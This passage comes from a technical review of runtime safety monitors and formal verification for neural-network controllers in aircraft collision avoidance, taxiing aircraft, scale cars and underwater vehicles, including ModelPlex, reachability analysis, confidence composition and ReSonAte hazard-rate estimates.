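That result becomes outdated as the encounter develops, so the monitor has to keep checking. Osipychev and colleagues describe a monitor that tracks the growing difference between the planned and actual paths, and either requests a new plan or switches to the backup.

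### The flight test

Boeing demonstrated the network in flight in 2021 at Grant County International Airport, near Moses Lake, Washington, with a second aircraft as the intruder. The team's paper, *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance*, appeared in the proceedings of an avionics conference in Portsmouth, Virginia (IEEE, 2022).

Cofer's presentation lists four demonstration cases:

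- **Normal conditions:** the aircraft met at various angles.
- **A moving weather cell:** the aircraft had to avoid a storm as well as traffic. The network that Osipychev and colleagues describe takes in the position of only one other object, so a plan that avoids the intruder could still lead into the storm. A monitor that predicts the storm's path can reject such a plan without any change to the network.
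- **An intentionally defective network:** this tested whether the monitor could protect the aircraft from bad plans.
- **Replanning:** the system made a new plan to extend the assessment horizon.

Cofer does not give the number of encounters, separate the flown cases from the simulated ones, or report how often the monitor rejected the network's plan. He also does not describe the defect or say how far apart the aircraft passed in that case. The kind of defect matters because a network that turns towards the intruder is much easier to detect than one whose plans fall 100 m short of the required distance. The presentation therefore shows which situations the team tried, but not how often the monitor missed an unsafe plan or raised a false alarm.

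The monitor's prediction depends on whether the aircraft can follow the plans. Osipychev and colleagues tested this in four encounters, with the intruder crossing from the left, crossing from the right, approaching head-on and flying the same course. In all four, the aircraft's controller corrected for differences between the simplified simulation and the aircraft's actual motion.

### What the Marabou analysis found

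In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) argues that simulations cannot guarantee a network's behaviour in every situation because they can cover only a finite number of encounters. Collins and Boeing therefore also analysed a version of the network with Marabou, a tool that searches a whole range of inputs for any that produce a forbidden output. Marabou either returns such an input, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

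The analysed version was small enough for this method. It had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, compared with 256 in the version that Osipychev and colleagues describe, and it controlled only the turn rate, not the speed. Its required distance was 2,000 m instead of 1,000 m. The 98% success rate may therefore not apply to it.

The main test concerned the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 m apart. The distance between them changes at the rate

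ḋ = v_i cos α − v_o cos φ

where v_i and v_o are the speeds of the intruder and the test aircraft. Both angles are measured from the line that runs from the test aircraft to the intruder. α is the angle to the intruder's heading, and φ is the angle to the test aircraft's heading after its next turn. If the speeds are equal, the aircraft get closer whenever α is larger than φ.

Since the test aircraft can turn at most 3° in a second, the network's decision affects the result only if the two headings differ by less than 3°. For example, suppose both aircraft fly at 60 m/s and the intruder is directly to the right of the test aircraft, pointing 2° towards it. If the test aircraft flies straight on, the distance between them shrinks at about 2 m/s. If it turns 3° to the left, the distance grows at about 1 m/s.

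Marabou found counterexamples for every intruder direction the team sampled. In each one, the network let the distance to the intruder shrink when a turn would have prevented it. Cofer describes this as an unintended failure to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. The likely cause is that training episodes rarely reached that distance.

Marabou also confirmed some of the expected behaviour in a narrower case. When the test aircraft is on its planned course and the intruder is alongside, flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m from it, the test aircraft always turns away. The team checked six types of encounter, including head-on and overtaking ones, and found unexpected outputs in five.

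A separate test measured how sensitive the network was to small errors in its inputs. At one of five test points, a change of 0.02 on the network's input scale, equal to 3.6° for an angle, switched its command from a hard left turn to a right turn. With noisy sensor data, the aircraft could alternate between the two.

### Combining the analysis with the monitor

The counterexamples do not show that the network's plans would cause a loss of separation, because each one covers a single second and Marabou did not establish whether a real encounter could reach that situation. The monitor examines the whole plan for the encounter in progress, so it can reject a plan with a bad turn whether or not Marabou found the flaw. If the bad turn is two minutes ahead, the backup has two minutes to avoid it, whereas a monitor that waited until the aircraft were 2,000 m apart would leave the backup almost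 no time.

The analysis gives engineers information that a monitor cannot provide before flight. They can add the counterexamples to the training data or start training episodes from those situations. A network improved this way would also need the backup less often, which matters if the backup has weaknesses.

Engineers can also use a design-time proof to decide what to monitor. Julian worked with networks based on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that normally store their decisions in a large table. Julian's method first calculates limits on the network's outputs, then works out every way an encounter could develop. It proved some networks safe, assuming the aircraft's movements stay within set bounds. With looser bounds, unsafe encounters became possible. A runtime monitor could check those bounds during the encounter, and the proof would then provide the kind of conditional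 evidence DARPA wanted.

Cofer suggests that networks like this one, with a few well-defined numerical inputs, could eventually qualify for even the most critical aircraft functions, because engineers may be able to show that they have no unintended behaviour. He does not expect this soon for complex networks that process images. The Marabou results support his view that the analysis is feasible, although this network did not pass.

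### Where the prediction can fail

The monitor's prediction is least reliable when the intruder manoeuvres. Boeing trained the network assuming that the intruder keeps its course and does not react. In the head-on example, the 30° turn gives a predicted distance of 2.4 km. If the intruder turns 10° towards the test aircraft's new path after ten seconds, the distance falls to about 1.7 km, and the accepted plan is no longer safe. Pilots who see another aircraft are quite likely to turn, and they may turn the wrong way.

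Frequent reassessment helps if there is still time for a new plan. The monitor could also predict a range of possible paths instead of one. In the approach Miller and colleagues describe, the monitor calculates every state the system could reach, given the uncertainty in its measurements and model, and switches if any is unsafe. For an intruder that might turn either way, this range widens quickly, so the monitor would reject many plans that would have been safe.

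A missing ADS-B signal is a more basic problem. If the signal stops during an encounter, the monitor can extend the intruder's last known path. But if the intruder turns at 3° per second, the predicted position is off to the side by about 150 m after 10 seconds and 570 m after 20. If the intruder never transmits at all, there is no alert, neither planner starts, and the monitor has no path to assess.

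In Cofer's diagram of the collision-avoidance system, ADS-B is the only source for the intruder's position, so one wrong position would introduce the same error into the network, the backup planner and the monitor. The taxiing architecture reduced this risk by giving its monitors other sources of position data.

Newer detect-and-avoid systems add radar. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Autonomous Detect-and-Avoid Capabilities Demonstrated with Expanded Flight Tests* (2026) describes Vigilant Aerospace flights that used onboard radar to detect aircraft without transponders. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) describes a system that alerts remote pilots both to these aircraft and to ones that broadcast their position. Collins supplied a prototype ground radar for those tests.

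The assessment horizon can also be too short. Suppose two aircraft on slightly converging courses are 5,000 m apart and closing at 20 m/s. They will be within 2,000 m after 150 seconds, but a monitor that predicts only 120 seconds ahead will accept the plan. A longer horizon, however, makes the prediction less accurate. At 60 m/s, an error of 1° in the intruder's heading shifts its predicted position by 63 m after 60 seconds and by 420 m at the end of the 400-second plan. Replanning during the encounter, as in Cofer's fourth case, is a reasonable compromise because each assessment starts from fresh measurements.

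Finally, both plans may be unsafe, most likely when a late alert leaves both planners too little room. Cofer's diagram does not show what the selector does in that case. One solution is to accept the network's plan only while a safe backup plan remains available. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) developed this idea as Black-Box Simplex, in which checks during operation remove the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance. Miller and colleagues caution that this guarantees safety only if the backup can also keep the vehicle safe after its checked sequence of moves ends. A turn by the intruder can make even a recently approved backup plan unsafe. The aircraft might still be able to climb or descend, which the network never considers because it plans in two dimensions.

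## Monitors derived from proofs and physical models

The collision-avoidance monitor predicts the paths of two aircraft, so its accuracy depends on its model of their motion. HRL wanted to check the model as well. At the start of its ExACT project, HRL explained that a vehicle's safety proof depends on assumptions about factors such as road friction, tire condition and tire response, and that the runtime monitor's job includes tracking whether those assumptions still hold.

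### The test on the Army's MRZR

HRL and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center tested HRL's toolkit on an autonomous Polaris MRZR. According to DARPA, the toolkit contained mathematical models of the learned components, computer-checked proofs of safety, and a monitor that measures how far the vehicle departs from the model. HRL first used the toolkit to find situations in which the AI might behave unexpectedly, and confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behaviour. The two teams then installed the toolkit and the learned components on the real vehicle.

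The MRZR had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles. The proof covered one step in the vehicle's perception, not its planning or steering. In that step, learned software classified each point measured by the LIDAR, a laser distance sensor, as "ground" or "non-ground" so that the vehicle could identify obstacles. DARPA reports that the software satisfied "mathematical correctness properties" and performed much better than a baseline. It does not name the properties, give speeds, distances or the number of runs, or report whether the monitor detected any departure from the model.

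HRL worked on the steering separately. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues describe a neural network that drives the MRZR towards a series of waypoints. They also built a "safety net" that checks each of the network's commands and substitutes a safe one if necessary. A tool called ModelPlex generated the safety net from a proof.

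### How ModelPlex turns a proof into a monitor

ModelPlex is part of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Engineers use KeYmaera X to prove that a model of the vehicle is safe, but the real vehicle runs different software in conditions that never match the model exactly. ModelPlex produces checks that compare the real vehicle's behavior with the model.

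Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a deliberately simple example. A car is at position p and must keep p above zero, as if there were a wall at zero. The controller sets the velocity v directly, with negative values towards the wall, and runs at least once every T seconds. The model repeats two steps any number of times:

1. The controller chooses any v for which p + Tv > 0.
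2. The car moves at velocity v for at most T seconds.

KeYmaera X proves by induction that the car never reaches the wall. If p is positive when a cycle begins, the rule in step 1 keeps it positive for the whole cycle, so the next cycle also begins with a positive p. The proof covers trips of any length and every controller that obeys the rule.

ModelPlex then derives a formula that describes which actions the model allows the controller to take:

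p⁺ = p, p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

The plus signs mark values after the controller has run, and t is the clock that measures the cycle. During operation, the monitor inserts the real values and checks the formula. If the car is 10 m from the wall and T is 0.5 s, a velocity of −15 m/s passes because it leaves the car at least 2.5 m from the wall. A velocity of −25 m/s fails, and a fallback controller takes over.

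This check covers only the controller. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes monitors that also compare the observed motion with the model. In the example, the position after t seconds should be p + vt. If the car should be 2.5 m from the wall but the sensor shows 1 m, the car is not moving as the model predicts, and the proof no longer applies. The system then triggers the fallback even if every command was acceptable.

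Small measurement errors would make an exact comparison fail constantly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give only uncertain information about the state.

ModelPlex derives the monitor's condition by proof, so engineers don't have to write it by hand and verify it separately. Checking the condition takes only a few arithmetic comparisons. Most of the work is building a model that is simple enough for a proof but close enough to the real vehicle.

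### Why the safety net did not run on the real vehicle

A waypoint for the MRZR specifies a location, a heading and a maximum speed. Kopylov and colleagues represent the vehicle by two points, one turning radius to its left and one turning radius to its right. The vehicle has reached the waypoint when each point is within 2ε of its target, where ε sets the tolerance. With a turning radius of 5 m and an ε of 0.17 m, the vehicle can be up to 0.34 m out of position if its heading is perfect, or up to about 4° off in heading if its position is perfect. These coordinates also made the proof practical, because with ordinary ones the formulas were so large that software spent hours trying to simplify them.

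Kopylov and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a safe command keeps the vehicle in a safe state, meaning one from which it can still reach the waypoint. They also proved that in every safe state, either the vehicle has arrived or a safe steering command exists. The proof took several person-months, and they believed it was the largest safety proof yet completed in KeYmaera X.

To make it possible, they assumed that the vehicle is a single point on flat ground, that it steers instantly, and that the controller can act at any moment. The last assumption matters because the second statement guarantees only that a steering command stays safe for some positive length of time, which could be shorter than the interval between two commands from a real computer.

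In a simulation with a similarly simple vehicle, an early network reached more than 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the safety net also worked. The real MRZR responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, so HRL retrained the network on a more realistic vehicle model. The Army's evaluators reported that the new network followed the planned path more closely and consistently than the existing controller, but that it sometimes accelerated too aggressively and did not feel sufficiently in control at high speed.

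The safety net still relied on the simple model, and Kopylov and colleagues describe it as "not yet applicable to the real vehicle", so the network drove the MRZR without it. The researchers hoped to prove similar theorems for a vehicle with several wheels, friction and delayed steering, but thought their current manual approach was unlikely to work for this.

Prebet and colleagues later found the same kind of mismatch between the written specification for a highway-driving problem and the simulator that came with it. They tried to fix the inconsistencies, but still found numerous unsafe actions by networks trained in the simulator.

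### Real-time reachability on a one-tenth-scale car

Vanderbilt's monitor does most of its calculations while the vehicle is moving. It computes a region that contains every position the vehicle could reach within a fixed time, and switches to a safety controller if that region touches an obstacle. Karsai describes the method, which repeats these steps:

1. Start with a box of states that contains the vehicle's true state, allowing for measurement error.
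2. Take the network's latest command and assume it stays fixed for the whole prediction.
3. Use the equations of motion to expand and move the box, so that it always contains every possible path.
4. Compare the boxes with the obstacles.
5. Use the network's command if no box touches an obstacle, and the safety controller otherwise.

The boxes are an over-approximation, so they also include some states the vehicle cannot reach. This can cause false alarms, but if the boxes don't overlap an obstacle, no path the model allows will hit it.

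Suppose a small car's estimated speed is 1 m/s, with errors of up to 0.1 m/s in speed and 0.05 m in position. After one second, it could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.15 m ahead. An obstacle 1.1 m ahead would trigger the safety controller, although the car would most likely have travelled only 1 m.

The Vanderbilt team demonstrated the monitor on F1/10, a one-tenth-scale car, in simulation and on embedded hardware. A neural network used camera images to choose a steering direction, such as straight or slightly left, while the speed stayed fixed. The monitor predicted the effect of each choice with a standard model of a steered car, without using the images.

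The algorithm produces a usable answer early and improves it while time remains, so engineers can set a fixed limit on its computing time. The team wrote it in C without recursion or dynamic memory, which make a program's running time and memory use harder to predict. Karsai gives no measured run times or collision counts for the car, so the demonstration does not show how much precision the monitor loses to meet its deadline.

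As with the collision-avoidance monitor, the prediction has to extend far enough ahead. With a one-second horizon, the monitor checks about 1 m of road for a car moving at 1 m/s. If the safety controller brakes at 2 m/s², the car needs only 0.25 m to stop. At 5 m/s, the monitor checks about 5 m, but the car needs 6.25 m, so the monitor could accept a command and then detect an obstacle too late for the car to stop before reaching it.

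### Combining proof and prediction

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University combined ModelPlex with reachability analysis because each makes up for a weakness in the other. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022), ModelPlex checks whether the vehicle can still reach its waypoint, and reachability analysis checks for collisions in the near future. The network keeps control if only the ModelPlex check fails, but if the reachability check fails, a fallback controller steers the vehicle back towards a state that passes both checks.

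With DARPA funding, they tested the system on simulated racing cars. On an L-shaped track, the network stayed close to the centreline, but ModelPlex still raised several alarms, some of them because its model left out wheel slip and the steering drivers use to correct a skid. The reachability monitor raised no alarms. On two other tracks, the network drove off the road when it ran alone, while the combined system kept the car on the track.

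This arrangement reduces unnecessary interventions but weakens the guarantee. When the ModelPlex check fails, the system no longer has a proof that the car can reach its waypoint. It then searches for a recovery state by testing a sample of nearby commands, but it may not find one. Lin and colleagues also assume that the vehicle model is accurate within a set tolerance, so their monitor does not test the model.

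### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof may rest on several assumptions that no sensor can measure directly. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) describe a way to estimate how likely the proof is to apply at a given moment. The team, mostly from the University of Pennsylvania, verifies the system under stated assumptions. It then builds a monitor for each assumption and calibrates it on recorded data, so that an assumption rated 80% likely holds about 80% of the time, and combines the monitors' confidences into the overall estimate.

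If safety requires two assumptions, the simplest combinations are the product and the weighted average:

C = M₁ × M₂ or C = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂

M₁ and M₂ are the two confidences, and the weights sum to 1. If one monitor gives 0.95 and the other 0.10, the product is 0.095, while the equally weighted average is 0.525. The product is more sensible because the proof fails if either assumption fails, but the product is exact only if the assumptions are independent. If each assumption holds half the time and exactly one holds at any moment, the product is 0.25 even though the proof never applies.

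Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems:

- **Mountain car:** a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill within 110 steps. The state assumption covers the starting position and sensor noise, and the motion assumption requires the car to move as it would on the less steep of two possible hills. The team recorded 2,002 runs.
- **Underwater vehicle:** a challenge problem from Assured Autonomy in which the vehicle must stay 10 to 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. The state assumption covers its distance and heading, and the motion assumption requires recent measurements to fit the vehicle model. In about a third of the 194 runs, a fin stuck and limited the turning rate.

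The table shows how well each method predicted safety. An area under the curve of 0.5 again means chance performance. Overconfidence is the largest amount by which the confidence exceeded the actual rate of safety, so a negative number means the monitor was always too cautious.

| Method | Area under curve: car | Area under curve: underwater vehicle | Overconfidence: car | Overconfidence: underwater vehicle |
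|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Product squared | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Every combination predicted safety better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate need data recorded from both monitors together, while the product lets engineers develop each monitor separately. The Bayesian estimate best separated safe from unsafe moments for the underwater vehicle, but it was badly overconfident for the car.

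The assumptions were also closely related to safety. When the assumptions did not hold, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. An alarm from these monitors is therefore better evidence of danger than one from Vanderbilt's image monitors, which react to any unusual image.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a limit on the product's average calibration error:

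error ≤ max[4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, and Var is the variance of each monitor's output. For the mountain car these errors were about 0.16 and 0.32, so the limit is at least 0.53, while the measured error was 0.09. The formula is too loose to certify a monitor like this one, but it would be more useful with better calibrated monitors. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than as the final test of safety.

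### Automatically derived assumptions for TaxiNet

The Pennsylvania team had to choose assumptions that its monitors could check. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes how researchers from NASA's Ames Research Center, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing used software to derive the assumption for TaxiNet automatically, without analysing the network. They modelled only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and allowed the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm then worked backwards from every unsafe state to find the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe, meaning within 8 m of the centreline and heading within 35° of its direction.

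The smallest version divides position and heading each into left, centre and right, and the resulting monitor has seven states. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right. The aircraft is now on the right and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the heading limit. The monitor therefore accepts only estimates that cause a left turn and aborts on any other.

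The monitor doesn't need the aircraft's true position. In this model, the estimates determine the steering commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft goes, so the monitor in effect tracks the position from a known start. It therefore doesn't rely on GPS, but a skid or a gust of wind could move the real aircraft without the monitor detecting it.

The method also works with finer divisions. With 101 position intervals, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, but the monitor has only 301. The software took 82 seconds to generate the monitor on a laptop.

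The team used 11,108 images to estimate how often TaxiNet makes each kind of error. A separate analysis confirmed that the monitored system never broke either safety rule in the model. However, the probability of an abort approached 1 as runs got longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. Assuming errors are independent, the published error rates give a nearly 8% probability of an abort within the first two estimates, so the aircraft would be safe but would stop too often to be of much use.

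### Guarantees and late detection

| Monitor | What it guarantees while the check passes | Main assumptions | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex | Safety for an unlimited time | The vehicle moves as in the proof, and sensor errors stay within the allowance | Simulated vehicles |
| Real-time reachability | No collision within the prediction time | The equations of motion and obstacle positions are correct, and the command stays fixed | One-tenth-scale car |
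| Confidence composition | A probability of safety with a bounded average error | The calibration data represent operation, and the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence | Simulated underwater vehicle |
| TaxiNet assumption | Position and heading stay within limits | The start is known, and the aircraft moves as in the model | Mathematical model with error rates from images |

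Of these methods, ModelPlex offers the strongest guarantee, but it depends on a model that engineers can prove safe. Reachability can handle a more realistic model because it predicts only a short time ahead. If that model is wrong, the monitor calculates the wrong boxes and raises no alarm. To catch the error, engineers would need a separate check of the motion, like the one in ModelPlex or Ruchkin and colleagues' motion monitor.

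A monitor can detect a fault too late to prevent harm. In the ModelPlex example, a car 10 m from a wall is commanded to move at −15 m/s and should stop its approach 2.5 m from the wall. If it moves at −21 m/s instead, it hits the wall before the half-second cycle ends, and the monitor detects the mismatch only at its next check, after the collision. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee a safe fallback only if engineers can limit how far the real motion departs from the model. Otherwise the fallback can only reduce the harm. If the car's speed could be wrong by up to 6 m/s, the condition becomes p + T(v − 6) > 0, and the monitor rejects any approach from 10 m at 14 m/s or more.

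Some assumptions are difficult to test before the vehicle depends on them. The vehicle in the earlier example needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s on dry pavement and 33 m on wet pavement. If it starts to brake at that speed 25 m from an obstacle on a wet road, the monitor could detect the weak braking within half a second, but by then the vehicle has about 20 m left and needs more than 28 m to stop. A brief brake test earlier would have revealed the problem in time.

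The TaxiNet monitor acts before the controller carries out an unsafe command, but its model ends at the abort and omits the aircraft's stopping distance. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² rolls another 6.25 m. If it is 5 m from the centreline and pointing 35° outwards when the monitor aborts, it stops about 8.6 m from the line, beyond the 8 m limit.

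## Underwater vehicle monitors and running estimates of risk

A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait when a monitor raises an alarm, but an underwater vehicle far from its operators may not have such a simple option. Northrop Grumman's challenge problem for Assured Autonomy was to inspect seafloor infrastructure, such as a pipeline. The Vanderbilt team that worked on it wanted a vehicle capable of graduated responses, such as slowing down, rebalancing its thrusters or surfacing. The team also developed ReSonAte, which combines the outputs of several monitors into a running estimate of how likely a collision is.

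### Inspecting a pipeline without a map

The vehicle had to follow its route without a map or earlier experience of the area. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, includes a diagram of the software. One neural network interprets the sonar images and outputs information about the pipe and any obstacles. A second network uses this information to choose a speed and heading, which a conventional controller carries out.

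Neema pointed out that underwater missions are slow and long, and that navigation, sensing and communication are all difficult. Each of these difficulties causes problems for a monitor. Satellite signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so it cannot check its position by GPS as the Collins Aerospace system did on the taxiway. Cameras see only a short distance, and sonar can lose a pipe because sediment covers it. Communication by sound is too slow for an operator to look at every doubtful image and decide what to do.

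False alarms are also a bigger problem on long missions. A monitor that checks once a second and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks would raise about four false alarms in a 12-hour inspection. If the vehicle surfaced each time, it might never finish. The vehicle cannot always stop in place either, because a torpedo-shaped vehicle steers with fins, which work only while it is moving.

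DARPA reports that the learned component greatly reduced the time and energy the test mission needed. The vehicle worked from basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, and it combined what would normally be several missions into one. DARPA gives no figures for these benefits of the learned component, and it does not say what the monitors detected or whether the test took place in water or in a simulator.

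### From simulated missions to a network with a monitor

Vanderbilt's main product was the ALC toolchain, a set of engineering tools for building vehicles with learned components. Karsai and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Engineers model the vehicle's hardware and software as connected blocks and choose a version of each component.
2. They define the mission and the environment, and the toolchain runs simulations across a range of settings and saves the results.
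3. The toolchain trains the network on the saved data.
4. Engineers run the trained network and build a monitor for it. The example for this step is a vehicle that loses sight of the pipe.
5. The vehicle runs new simulated missions, in which engineers measure, for instance, its distance from the ideal path and whether the pipe stays in the camera's view.

The toolchain records which data, settings and network version produced each result. These records are useful for monitors because each monitor is calibrated for a particular training set. If engineers retrain the network on new data but keep the old monitor, the monitor will compare incoming images with the wrong examples.

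The test results can also serve as evidence in an assurance case. Engineers can choose how to combine the evidence, for example by requiring any two of three supporting claims to hold.

According to *ALC Toolchain*, the tools also include real-time reachability, the method Vanderbilt demonstrated on a one-tenth-scale car. Karsai and colleagues measured its average overhead at about 7 to 20 ms over 20 runs with each of two controllers on a small embedded computer. They used a related method before operation to check that the command network would not steer Northrop Grumman's vehicle into an obstacle, but that check covered only a single control step.

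### What the BlueROV2 software monitored

Vanderbilt's public demonstration used the BlueROV2, a small underwater robot with six thrusters that a person normally controls through a cable. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) describe software that makes a simulated version autonomous. The software makes decisions using a behavior tree, a branching program that repeatedly checks a list of conditions and runs the highest-priority action.

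| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Battery at or below its limit | Surface |
| Sensor failure | Surface |
| Obstacle closer than the mission allows | Abandon the mission and surface, avoiding obstacles |
| Battery only just sufficient for the return trip | Return home |
| Maximum distance from home reached | Return home |
| Pipe lost for more than 120 seconds | Circle until the sonar finds it again |
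| Sonar image unlike the training data | Slow down, then stop estimating the pipe's position if the image becomes more unusual |
| Weak horizontal thruster | Rebalance the thrusters or switch off a pair |
| Weak vertical thruster | Give a warning, and surface if it persists |

The first six rows are in order of priority, so a low battery overrides everything else. The 120-second limit prevents false alarms over buried stretches of pipe, but a vehicle moving at 1 m/s could travel 120 m in that time without detecting the pipe.

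The response to unusual sonar images is a good use of an imperfect monitor. Slowing down does little harm if the alarm is false, and the vehicle returns to full speed when the images look normal. If the images get worse, the software stops using the network's position estimates before they can misdirect the vehicle.

### Detecting a weak thruster

Stojcsics and colleagues tested the thruster monitor most thoroughly. Once a second, a neural network takes in 13 numbers: the command to each thruster, the speed of each thruster and the commanded change of heading. It classifies the vehicle as healthy or identifies the weak thruster and roughly how much of its efficiency remains.

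If a horizontal thruster is at 50% to 90% of its normal efficiency, the software weakens the opposing thruster to match, to keep the vehicle on course. For example, a thruster at 63% falls in the 60–70% class, so the software sets the opposing thruster to 65%. If efficiency is below 50%, the software switches off both thrusters, because something like a fishing net or a broken blade may be causing the fault, and the vehicle continues more slowly.

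A wrong diagnosis could make a healthy vehicle harder to steer, so a second component checks each classification. It uses the conformal method to calculate a p-value for every possible class. Credibility is the p-value of the class that the network chose, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. The software accepts the diagnosis if

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1

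The team chose the weights by a search on eight test sequences. The negative weight is odd because it makes the software less likely to accept a diagnosis when no other class is plausible. For example, the software rejects a diagnosis with a credibility of 0.2 and a confidence of 1. It accepts one with a credibility of 0 and a confidence of 0.3, even though another class has a p-value of 0.7. Such cases may have been rare in the test sequences, but an engineer would struggle to justify this rule in an assurance case.

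The check still helped in the simulated missions. The network alone was wrong 16% of the time, while about 5.5% of the classifications that passed the check were wrong. The published figures imply that the check rejected about 70% of the wrong classifications and fewer than 2% of the correct ones. When the check rejects a classification, however, the software treats the thrusters as healthy, so a real fault goes uncorrected until the network produces a diagnosis that passes.

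The team ran 60 missions, three for each of 20 kinds of horizontal thruster fault, first without the system and then with it. The vehicle failed to finish 27 missions without the system and only 6 with it. The average time from fault to correction was 2.4 seconds. All six remaining failures involved a rear thruster at 41% efficiency, and the vehicle failed every mission with that fault. Switching off a pair of thrusters worked at the front but not at the rear, at least within the 150-second limit.

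Stojcsics and colleagues report that the system reduced the average cross-track error from 5.75 m to 1.63 m, but the second figure leaves out the failed missions. Averaged over all 20 kinds of fault, the error fell from 5.75 m to about 2.0 m, still a large improvement.

These missions followed waypoints instead of a pipe. Vanderbilt University's *CP2 Thruster Degradations* (2021) presents videos in which the same system tracks a pipe and detects a weakened thruster within one to five seconds. Those runs were also simulations, and Stojcsics and colleagues left the move to a real BlueROV2 for later work. Neither Vanderbilt's accounts nor DARPA's describe a sea trial of the monitors, although Northrop Grumman may have run one without publishing it.

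### How ReSonAte calculates a hazard rate

The BlueROV2's failsafes respond to one condition at a time. A weak thruster and a nearby obstacle may each be manageable, but together they could be much more dangerous. Dynamic assurance is meant to account for such combinations. In *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*, from Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems, the inputs to dynamic assurance include monitor outputs, detected faults and the state of the environment. Engineers have not widely adopted this approach. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that traditional methods often keep design-time and runtime evidence separate, which makes assurance cases hard to maintain as a system changes.

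*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool for analysing hazards. Threats are on the left, consequences are on the right, and the "top event" in the middle is the moment when the system loses control of the hazard. Barriers before the top event can prevent it, and barriers after it can still prevent the consequences.

Their main example is a simulated car:

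- **Threats:** a pedestrian crosses the road, or another vehicle is in the way.
- **First barrier:** the neural network that drives the car slows down in time.
- **Top event:** the car approaches the obstruction too fast.
- **Second barrier:** an automatic emergency brake, which uses radar, stops the car.
- **Consequence:** a collision.

An ordinary bow-tie diagram is fixed. In ReSonAte, the frequency of each threat and the success probability of each barrier can depend on the current state, which includes known faults, the weather and monitor outputs. If a monitor detects a blurred camera, for example, the driving network becomes less likely to slow down in time. The software then calculates the rate of the top event and the rate of collisions:

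R(top) = R(T₁) × [1 − P(B₁)] + R(T₂) × [1 − P(B₂)]

R(collision) = R(top) × [1 − P(B₃)]

R(T₁) and R(T₂) are the rates at which the car meets pedestrians and vehicles. P(B₁) and P(B₂) are the probabilities that the network responds correctly to each, and P(B₃) is the probability that the emergency brake works. If the collision rate λ stays constant for a time t, the probability of at least one collision is

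P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose, for illustration, that the car meets 0.5 pedestrians and one obstructing vehicle per minute. In good conditions, the network handles 95% of these encounters, and the emergency brake handles 90% of the rest. The top event then occurs 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 times a minute, and a collision occurs 0.075 × 0.1 = 0.0075 times a minute. The table shows how these rates change as conditions get worse.

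| Condition | Network succeeds | Brake succeeds | Collisions per minute | Chance of a collision in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 90% | 0.0075 | 0.7% |
| Blurred camera | 60% | 90% | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| Blurred camera and heavy rain | 60% | 70% | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| Blurred camera and failed radar | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 45% |

Engineers set the highest acceptable rate for each level of severity. If the estimate exceeds that limit, the corresponding claim in the assurance case no longer holds, and the vehicle can carry out a contingency plan. For example, a car can stop, or an underwater vehicle can surface. In the car example, a limit of 0.1 collisions per minute would let the car continue with a blurred camera in dry weather but not in heavy rain.

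The calculation assumes that barriers fail independently once the state is known, so the estimate would be too low if an undetected fault disabled several barriers at once. In Hartsell and colleagues' car, the same software component carries out both the network's driving plan and the emergency brake's override. If this component failed undetected 1% of the time in the normal case above, the true collision rate would be about 0.022 per minute, three times the estimate.

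### Where the probabilities come from

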